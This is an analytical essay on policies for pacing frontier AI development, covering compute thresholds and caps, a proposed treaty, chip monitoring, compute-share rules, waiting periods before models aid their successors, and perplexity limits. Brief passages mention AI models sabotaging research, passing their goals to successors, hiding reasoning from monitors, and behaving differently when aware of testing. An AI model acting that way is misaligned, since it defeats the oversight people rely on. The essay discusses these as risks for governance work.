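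Several states have kept the 10²⁶ figure. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the duties. All these developers must publish a report on the model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

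A bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 comes closer to a prohibition. It would bar companies from releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

| Rule | Threshold | Status | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Testing, incident reports, cybersecurity |
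| Biden's executive order | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the federal government |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force since January 2026 | Published safety plans, incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Enacted in December 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Signed in July 2026 | The same, plus yearly independent audits |
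| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ FLOP | Not law | Federal testing before release |

None of these rules forbids training. Under SB 53, a company in California that planned a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to publish its safety plan and report incidents, and a large developer that failed to do so could pay a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law does not let the state stop a run for being too large.

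California may go further. In November 2026, the governor's office recommended giving the state the power to limit recursive self-improvement and to order the emergency shutdown of a model (Random Length News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, explains that the state would limit recursive self-improvement by capping the compute a company devotes to AI-run AI research. That would be a real cap, but on one use of chips rather than on the size of a training run. The legislature has not yet voted on the proposal.

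Even a threshold that only triggers duties can be contentious. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objects to a proposed federal line at 10²⁵ FLOP, arguing that it would raise costs for smaller developers and so favour the largest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he puts the leading models at about 10²⁷, 100 times the proposed line. A fixed threshold covers more developers as training runs grow. Only a few models now exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

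### A treaty that would forbid large runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI make the most detailed proposal for a cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe that building it with present methods could lead to human extinction, and they want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building it until researchers have made it safe.

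The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit for the ban is about a tenth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and better methods will make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produce a more capable model by the time a treaty takes effect.

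MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training is part of the same agreement and would apply to models that already exist. Many of these models are freely available, so governments cannot stop people from running them, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications.

To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and inspections, and would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and need around a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take nearly two years and a run of 10²⁶ about 190 years. The owner of one small, unmonitored cluster would therefore have little chance of training a frontier model with present methods.

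The agreement would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes monitoring harder. It would exempt safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so inspectors could check compliance partly by interviewing them. Approved medium-sized training runs could use only methods on an agreed list, since a new method would be a sign that someone had broken the research rules.

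The treaty would let people keep using existing AI models, so it closely matches the policy of using current AI while limiting larger training runs. Scher and colleagues concede that people would still miss out on the benefits of better models, the United States would lose its technical lead, and inspectors might learn secrets. They also think the treaty might have to last for decades.

The treaty would give governments powers they could abuse, including the power to track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without the treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a far worse concentration of power. That reply is persuasive only if someone is likely to build superintelligence soon and be able to control it. Otherwise, the treaty would put researchers under surveillance to prevent something that might never happen.

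Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the treaty does not exist yet, so they suggest starting with measures that build trust, such as sharing information. An earlier proposal for a cap, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two plans that would let only a joint laboratory train models above a threshold, which Bilge sets at 10²³ FLOP and Miotti and Wasil set at 10²⁴.

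### Why training is easier to watch than use

Inspectors are more likely to find a training run than to find every copy of the finished model, because training takes far more chips than running one copy does. If one copy runs on 16 chips, the 100,000 chips used to train the model could run more than 6,000 copies, each in a different building. The training run would need one very large site with a great deal of electricity.

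Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, some of which smugglers have moved without records. He notes that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. But governments may refuse to open military data centres to inspectors from a rival country.

The same chips can train models and run them, so inspectors who find the chips would still have to distinguish inference from training, and permitted training from a prohibited run. One clue is the traffic between chips. In ordinary training, all the chips must combine their changes to the model's parameters after each step, which moves large amounts of data across the whole cluster. In inference, a small group of chips can hold a copy of the model and answer requests without contacting other groups. A monitor could measure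 or limit the traffic between groups.

Reinforcement learning makes this test less reliable. During this kind of training, the model spends much of its time generating answers for a scoring system, and the chips do the same work as when they serve customers. An inspector would need to know whether the developer later used those answers to change the model's parameters.

Engineers could build monitoring into chips so that each chip reports its location or the kind of work it is doing. Barnett describes the existing mechanisms as prototypes and says they must become strong enough to withstand attacks by governments. Until then, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

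If countries did not trust the monitoring, they could switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. Barnett treats this as a last resort because it would end the economic benefits of running existing models. Reliable verification therefore matters as much to people who want to use AI as to those who want to limit training. Without it, enforcing a strict limit on training would require giving up much of the use that the policy is meant to protect.

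### How fast a fixed cap weakens

Even perfect monitoring would not keep a fixed cap effective, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

compute needed = original compute / gᵗ

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and g is 3. After three years it takes 10²⁶/27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size would be well below the European threshold, though still above the treaty's cap. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60, and the difference has a large effect:

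| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Compute needed after three years | Time until it falls to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time until 16 H100s can do it in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 9-fold | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The estimates differ partly because researchers measure progress in different ways. The threefold figure comes from the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which used results on how well models predict text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute in this way:

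capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b represents the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and it averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

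This result depends heavily on k. If extra compute helps only a little, better methods must explain more of the progress. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models gives a reduction of about fourfold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give about twentyfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues report a range from 1 (no progress in methods) to 50 when they include statistical uncertainty. They could not explain why the Llama 3.1 result was so different.

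Estimates also depend on which models researchers study and whether they count better data and post-training as progress in methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues' central estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold when they looked at the most compute-efficient models instead of the most capable ones. Some methods save much more compute in large runs than in small ones, so a rate measured at the frontier may not apply to a developer working below a cap.

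Regulators could lower the cap each year to keep up with better training methods, but they would also have to monitor smaller clusters. If methods improved threefold a year, a limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall to less than one after three years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that governments could monitor those or that it would be right to try. This is their main argument for restricting research.

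Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate. An advance of that size could make a cap obsolete with little warning. A yearly review, such as the one California requires for SB 53 (Governor of California, 2025), would work better for steady progress than for sudden jumps.

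### Whether a cap also slows better methods

The table assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate under a cap. But researchers need compute for their experiments, so a strict cap might also slow the improvements that would weaken the cap. Barnett (2025) made the first empirical study of this, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the original papers gave enough information, he estimated how many operations the experiments took and how fast the researchers' hardware was.

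Many of the experiments were small. The original work on the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. 16 H100s could repeat it in about 40 minutes, based on the treaty's estimate of their speed. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were more efficient ways to do the same calculation and nobody had to train a whole model to confirm they worked. Some of these nine still required many chips for testing.

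Barnett then asked which innovations would have remained possible under a cap. He considered separate limits on the total operations a researcher may perform in a given period and on the hardware they may own. Capping operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Capping hardware at eight H100s, half of what MIRI's treaty would allow without monitoring, would have had about the same effect. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

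This cap was stricter than a limit on the size of each run. A researcher under the treaty could run many experiments as long as each one was small enough, and could probably have developed more of the innovations.

The study may still underestimate how much compute such research takes. Barnett counted published experiments, so his count mostly omits failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. He also left out post-training and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other hand, researchers who had plenty of compute had little reason to save it. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that suit small models.

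The count also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer, whose full value became clear only in large training runs, so half of the innovations is not the same as half of the progress.

A cap might have more effect in future. Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, the number of operations used to develop an innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware speed about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need around 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow progress. This depends on whether researchers need the extra compute or only use it because they have it.

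AI systems can also look for better methods, so the treaty may not be able to keep allowing unrestricted use of existing models. Barnett says in *The Closing Window* that governments would have to monitor inference if a model could substantially speed up the development of dangerous AI, because restrictions on human researchers would then be much less effective. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic so much that a treaty signed now might have to cover some inference as well as training.

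### Training spread across many sites

Developers could avoid a limit on cluster size by connecting many small clusters. Ordinary training exchanges data constantly, so it requires very fast connections. In newer methods of distributed training, each cluster works alone for many steps before sharing its changes with the others, so a slower connection, such as the internet, may be enough.

By the treaty's own figures, 100 clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million and could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a week. A thousand clusters would cost $500 million and could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in ten weeks. Each cluster would be small enough to escape monitoring. The actual run would take longer because slow connections would delay the clusters and they would use their chips less efficiently.

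Memory is another obstacle. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each hold about 1.3 terabytes, and the parameters of the largest open models take up around one terabyte. Training also requires room for other data, often several times as much as the parameters. A small cluster that can barely run such a model could not train it without dividing the model among several sites, which would increase the traffic between them. Barnett therefore suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, among other responses. Governments could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a skilled developer might disguise them.

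### Progress after pretraining

Caputo argues that many AI rules rest on the assumption that better models come mainly from larger pretraining runs. He wrote in early 2025, when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest runs. Training compute has kept growing since then, but the progress of reasoning models has confirmed much of his concern about that assumption.

A cap on total training compute can include reinforcement learning if the law says so and companies keep honest records, but it cannot include the compute that customers later use for longer reasoning. Barnett replies that if inference scaling became dangerous only with very large amounts of compute, it might require large clusters that governments were already monitoring. That monitoring would not cover abilities that need only moderate amounts of inference, or models whose answers developers use to train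 other models.

Suppose a developer has an existing large model write a trillion words of explanations and then trains a small model on them. The small model's training might stay below a cap even though writing the text took more compute than the training. If the law counted only the final training run, developers could move much of the work outside the limit. Regulators who also counted the writing would have to decide which past uses of older models contributed to a new one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions this accounting problem.

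### Whether compute is a good measure of danger

Critics of caps and thresholds object that training compute is a poor proxy for risk. Bommasani and colleagues, in a report requested by California's governor, point out that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute. A specialised biology model might be dangerous after a much smaller training run than a chatbot needs. Training compute also doesn't measure how widely people use a model or whether anyone can download its parameters. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53 (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*), finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risks in future.

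The best defence of compute caps is that a developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, and the company that operates the data centre may be able to check the estimate. Nobody can test a model until it exists, or measure its effects on society until people use it. By then it may be too late to prevent the harm, particularly if the developer has released the model's parameters. Compute is therefore the most practical measure for a government that wants to stop a dangerous model before it exists.

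Bommasani and colleagues accept these advantages but recommend using compute at most as an initial filter. A developer above the compute threshold would receive closer attention, and tests of the model and evidence about its use would then determine what else the law required. The EU already allows for some of this. Its regulators can consider a model's test results or its number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert them to a risky model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

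The proxy objection is therefore stronger against a cap than against a threshold. A threshold that covers a harmless model creates some unnecessary paperwork for the developer, but a cap prevents the model from being trained, so society loses any benefits it would have had. A dangerous model that takes little compute to train would escape both, and testing large models more carefully would not help to find it.

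A regulator could combine the two approaches by letting a large run proceed in stages and requiring the developer to pass safety tests before each stage. This would block fewer harmless models than a fixed cap, but it would work only if the tests could detect danger in a partly trained model. Supporters of a cap, such as Al Ramiah and colleagues, doubt that tests can reveal unknown ways a model could fail. If they are right, a crude limit on compute may be safer than a more precise rule based on tests, even though it would sometimes block a harmless model.

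## Rules on how companies divide their compute and use their models

A limit on the size of training runs may miss many of the strongest models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet 机器之心. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than that to train a model. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies use so much of it to run experiments, generate synthetic data and do reinforcement learning.

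Some proposals would regulate how a company divides all its compute, which models it may use for research, or how capable its next model may be. A good rule of this kind would leave people free to use existing AI and would slow progress most where the risk is highest. It would also be hard to evade, and outsiders could check whether companies obeyed it.

### A plan to reserve compute for customers and safety

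In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a plan for the US government. The group wrote it in about a week and calls the proposals tentative. The plan covers only American companies, so its value depends partly on how far those companies are ahead of China.

The proposal begins with a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their compute for external inference, and any chip without a customer's request to process would stand idle. Developers could not train models, run experiments or use AI agents for their own research. The AI Futures Project believes the government could impose this today with almost no preparation because the rule is simple. Any large job that serves no customer would be a violation, so auditors would not need to judge what the job was for.

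The pause would also stop safety research that needs chips. The group would like to exempt such research but thinks auditors would struggle to separate it from work that makes models more capable. It therefore treats the pause as a stopgap until the government can enforce minimum shares of compute for certain uses. For example, a company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 per cent for making its models more capable.

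A company could try to meet the safety minimum by relabelling its ordinary research as safety research. Much research helps with both safety and products. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and easier to sell. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the results and code from work done with the safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its products would then pay the whole cost and share the benefits with every competitor.

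Full publication could make the safety research less useful, because a company would not want to use its best training code in experiments it has to publish. The group would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. The group would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it to 25 per cent once the publication rules worked. A company could also donate the compute to outside safety organisations.

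### What the shares mean for a company with one million chips

Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 give two starting points for an example. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and R&D, and Anthropic spent about 60 per cent of its compute budget on R&D. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that 6 per cent of Anthropic's R&D compute went to safety work in one week of July 2026. If both companies had a million chips and the same 6 per cent applied to each, the rule would change their use as follows:

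| Use of the chips | Even split, as at OpenAI | Anthropic's split | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 500,000 | 400,000 | 700,000 |
| Safety research | 30,000 | 36,000 | 250,000 |
| Making models more capable | 470,000 | 564,000 | 50,000 |

Capability research would shrink by a factor of about 9 at the first company and 11 at the second. These factors are rough, because the 6 per cent safety share comes from a single week and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety. But even if the safety share at the first company were 20 per cent, capability research there would still shrink eightfold.

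Some safety research will also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that this spillover is worth another 5 per cent of a company's compute, or 50,000 chips in this example. With that included, the reduction is about fivefold at either company.

Progress would probably slow by a smaller factor than the cut in research compute, because it also depends on labour. Under the formula that fitted Kwa's guess about research at Anthropic, a 4.7-fold cut in research compute with the same labour would roughly halve the rate of progress (4.7^0.45 ≈ 2). However, AI agents now do part of the labour, and they run on the chips the rule would take away. If agents did all the research and their number fell in proportion to compute, progress would slow by the full factor of 4.7.

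The AI Futures Project is confident that strict rules would be worthwhile once a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. By then the slowdown would probably be closer to 4.7 than to 2.

A fixed share also limits capability research less as the company grows. If the company's stock of chips grew 3.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the world's inference capacity, 5 per cent of the total would reach 470,000 chips in less than two years, as many as capability research had before the rule. The AI Futures Project would deal with this by measuring the capability of companies' models, including unreleased ones, and changing the shares if progress were too fast.

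In the meantime, the company that started with an even split would have 40 per cent more chips for customers and the other would have 75 per cent more, which could ease the current shortage and lower prices. A company that could not find enough customers would have to leave chips idle or cut its research further.

### Ways around the minimum shares

A company could get around the limit on research by passing off some of it as service to customers. Suppose a developer wants ten million correct solutions to programming problems. An outside firm could buy access to the model, have it attempt the problems, check the answers and sell the correct ones to the developer. The computation would count towards the 70 per cent for customers, even though the developer would get the same data as if it had done the work itself.

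A developer could also train on the records of its customers' requests. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customer data or anything else they retain from external inference. The ban on purchases may be hard to apply, because a seller of text may not know which parts an AI wrote.

The ban on customer data could hinder safety training. For example, Anthropic might break the rule, as the AI Futures Project words it, if it trained a filter on records of the criminal operations it disrupted. An exception for safety training would help, but auditors would then have to judge which training was for safety, which the publication requirement was meant to avoid.

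Stockpiling is mainly a problem for the temporary pause. A company that expects a pause can generate training data beforehand and use it as soon as the pause ends. Its engineers can also spend the pause making inference more efficient, which helps customers but also means later research will need less compute. A pause that the government announces months ahead would therefore delay progress by less than its official length. The lasting minimum shares limit stockpiling more, because generating the data would use up part of the 5 per cent.

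Mislabelled research would be the hardest evasion to rule out. The AI Futures Project suggests audits as an alternative to publication. Auditors could check whether the work is really about safety and estimate how much the company would gain by using the findings in frontier models. The government would then adjust the minimum based on that estimate. Audits would protect trade secrets better than publication, but auditors would have to judge research that the company understands much better than they do.

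The rule would also need to define compute carefully. If it counted chips, a company could use its oldest ones to serve customers and keep the newest for research. Measuring their computing capacity in FLOP/s instead would prevent this.

### Auditors inside the companies

Someone has to check how a company uses its chips. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh, but it would prefer auditors with the same access as a privileged employee. These auditors could come from the government or from independent organisations.

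*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) describes how such inspections could work using existing records. AI companies log their experiments and the jobs that staff submit to the chips, and most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors with read-only access could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check the purpose of each. They could also monitor internal inference, question employees and have AI agents search the records for violations. Choussat and Khoja designed this scheme for a treaty between the United States and China, but a government could use it on its own companies first.

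Inspections of this kind work well for checking compute shares, because a violation has to be large to matter. In the example above, a company would need to hide 50,000 chips to double its capability research, and it would be difficult to keep a project of that size out of the job logs. Inspectors are more likely to miss that a logged job has been falsely described.

The volume of records would also make inspection difficult. Infobae reports that Anthropic analysed more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform. Its monitoring systems covered more than a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Human inspectors could read only a tiny part of such records, so they would depend on AI tools, perhaps including the company's own.

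METR's review of Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a good deal from inside a company, although Anthropic's redactions make it hard for the public to judge the review's conclusion. An auditor would not have this problem if it reported to a regulator that could see everything. According to 机器之心, both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes making embedded evaluators one of five elements of a law on frontier AI.

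### Waiting periods before a model may help to build the next one

The AI Futures Project also proposes restricting models instead of chips, as an alternative to the minimum shares. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers could use a new model immediately, so the public would have it before the company's own researchers, who usually get it first today.

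In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. During that time, the company may still use the model for safety and security work. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, as The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He argues that even a limited delay stops companies from immediately using a new model to develop its successor.

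Anthropic's own test results allow a rough comparison. The company scores models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. According to 机器之心, its best unreleased model scored 175.8 in August and 186.3 in November, a rise of 3.5 points a month. If that pace continues, the rules would keep researchers' AI tools behind the best model by these amounts:

| Rule | Wait after training | Who would have to follow it | Gap between the best model and the one in use |
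|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own rule | 14 days | Anthropic | 1.6 points |
| Amodei's proposal | 60 to 90 days | All frontier developers | 7 to 10.5 points |
| AI Futures Project's rule | About 9 months | American frontier developers | About 30 points |

Anthropic's November model was 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. A 60-day wait would set researchers back by about that much, and a 14-day wait by less than a quarter of it. The nine-month figure is the least certain because it extrapolates from only three months of data.

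A nine-month wait has more effect when progress is fast. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's released models gained about 1.8 points a month, and at that pace nine months amounts to only about 17 points. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because the rule would keep the newest models from contributing to a sharp acceleration in AI research but would have little downside if no such acceleration began. The wait would also delay the point at which a model capable of sabotaging research, or of giving its successor its own goals, could do so.

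The rule would disrupt a company's own work much more than its customers' use of its models. According to Infobae, Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work and contributes to more than 90 per cent. Almost all of that work would have to move to older models. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as AI research. If an engineer asked a new model to fix a slow database, for example, the decision might depend on whether the database held customers' invoices or training data. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

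A waiting rule for frontier developers also does not cover other companies. A start-up trying to build a competing model could use the newest public model for its research from the day it was released, unless the developer's filters blocked such requests.

Anthropic's version is weak on enforcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone outside the company checking the 14 days or publishing a record of which jobs used the new model. Anthropic also decides for itself which work counts as safety. Tech Trenches similarly complains that when Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, no outsider had seen the original date. But it accepts that the company did delay something, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October securities filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

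These are reasons to put the wait into law and let auditors see the job logs, but they don't show that waiting is useless. The 14-day rule at least gives a company practice separating the two kinds of work before a longer wait makes mistakes more serious.

### Limits on how well a model predicts text

Instead of regulating inputs such as chips, a rule could set a limit on the capability of the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. His measure is the loss of the pretrained model on text it has not seen:

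loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two rise and fall together. GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent (e^−0.99). GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to a probability of about 47 per cent.

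This small change in prediction came with very large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, and GPT-4, at a loss of about 0.91, could reason usefully step by step. OpenAI's models began producing important mathematical results at about 0.76. Pachocki stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

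Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. He named no number or date for the limit, as The Straits Times notes in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. If the companies chose the top of his window, they would have little time. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732, 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, and another drop of the same size would bring it to about 0.70.

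OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman then argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that society should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Tech Trenches points out that they gave no threshold, timetable or enforcement body either.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's figures in return. But he sees three problems with it as the basis for a limit, of which the most important is that it ignores reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models illustrate this:

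| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

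Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make the loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. It could change the last phase of pretraining or add a training goal besides predicting the next token, and reinforcement learning could still bring the finished model to the same level. Customers wouldn't notice, because they don't pay for a low loss. To get a lower score on a broad capability test, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor could more easily discover a lie.

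He also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller models trained with much more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a scoring flaw in any of them can cause misalignment. In an automated audit of four models, misbehaviour scores fell as the pretrained model got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

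That is thin evidence for a claim about safety. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it was also the most aware that it was being tested. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. He also concedes Pachocki's main worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors cannot read it. Kaplan expects monitors built on stronger models to partly make up for this.

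Loss is also difficult to compare across developers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection, and the published figures support it. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are only 3 points apart on Anthropic's capability index, but Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for its model and OpenAI reports 0.761 for its own. The companies use different test text and split text into tokens differently. A shared limit would need a common test set that no developer had trained on and a way to correct for the differences in tokens.

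In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds perplexity useful but estimates that it misses at least half of what it is meant to measure, since most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. The article also quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. More efficient methods weaken a compute cap, but they do not help a developer comply with a rule that sets a minimum loss.

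Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their essays might suggest. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and listed as one weakness that they miss the effect of reasoning. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add several other measures. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, these include broad tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a wait before the company uses it to develop a successor.

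### Which rules slow progress where it is most dangerous

The AI Futures Project regards all these rules as substitutes for limiting risk directly. In its preferred long-term system, independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. In its example, three companies could each incur a risk of about 1 per cent a month, which adds up to about 42 per cent over 18 months (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). The group admits that this is enormously high, but compares it with 75 per cent at full speed. If slower progress stretched the dangerous period to three years, each company's monthly limit would have to fall below 0.5 per cent to keep the total at about 40 per cent.

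Unlike a limit on compute share, a risk limit would reward companies for safer designs and for withdrawing a model that misbehaves. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate such risks, companies would press assessors for low figures, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. The simpler rules are harder to abuse because an auditor can count chips or check when a model finished training.

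| Rule | Effect on existing uses | Can outsiders check it? | Easiest way to evade it | Does it slow the most dangerous stage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause (100% external inference) | More chips for customers | Yes, from job logs | Stockpiling data | Only if it comes at the right time |
| Minimum shares (70% and 25%) | More chips for customers | Yes, from job logs | Mislabelling research | Partly |
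| Nine-month age rule | None for customers | With difficulty | Disguising AI research as other work | Yes |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | None for customers | Not at present | Calling the work safety research | Hardly |
| Perplexity limit | None | Only with a common test | More reinforcement learning | Only if danger follows pretraining |
| Risk limit | Could force a model's withdrawal | Depends on judgement | Pressure on assessors | Yes, if the estimates are good |

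Minimum shares only partly pass the last test because they slow every stage by a similar factor. Suppose that at full speed AI takes 24 months to become able to do most AI research, and then 4 months to become far more capable than people. Halving the pace adds 24 months to the first stage but only 4 to the second, when people would most need the time. A nine-month age rule would slow the second stage more. Even 4 months into that stage, researchers would still be using AI from before it began, so newer AI could not speed up their work and the stage would take much longer than 4 months.

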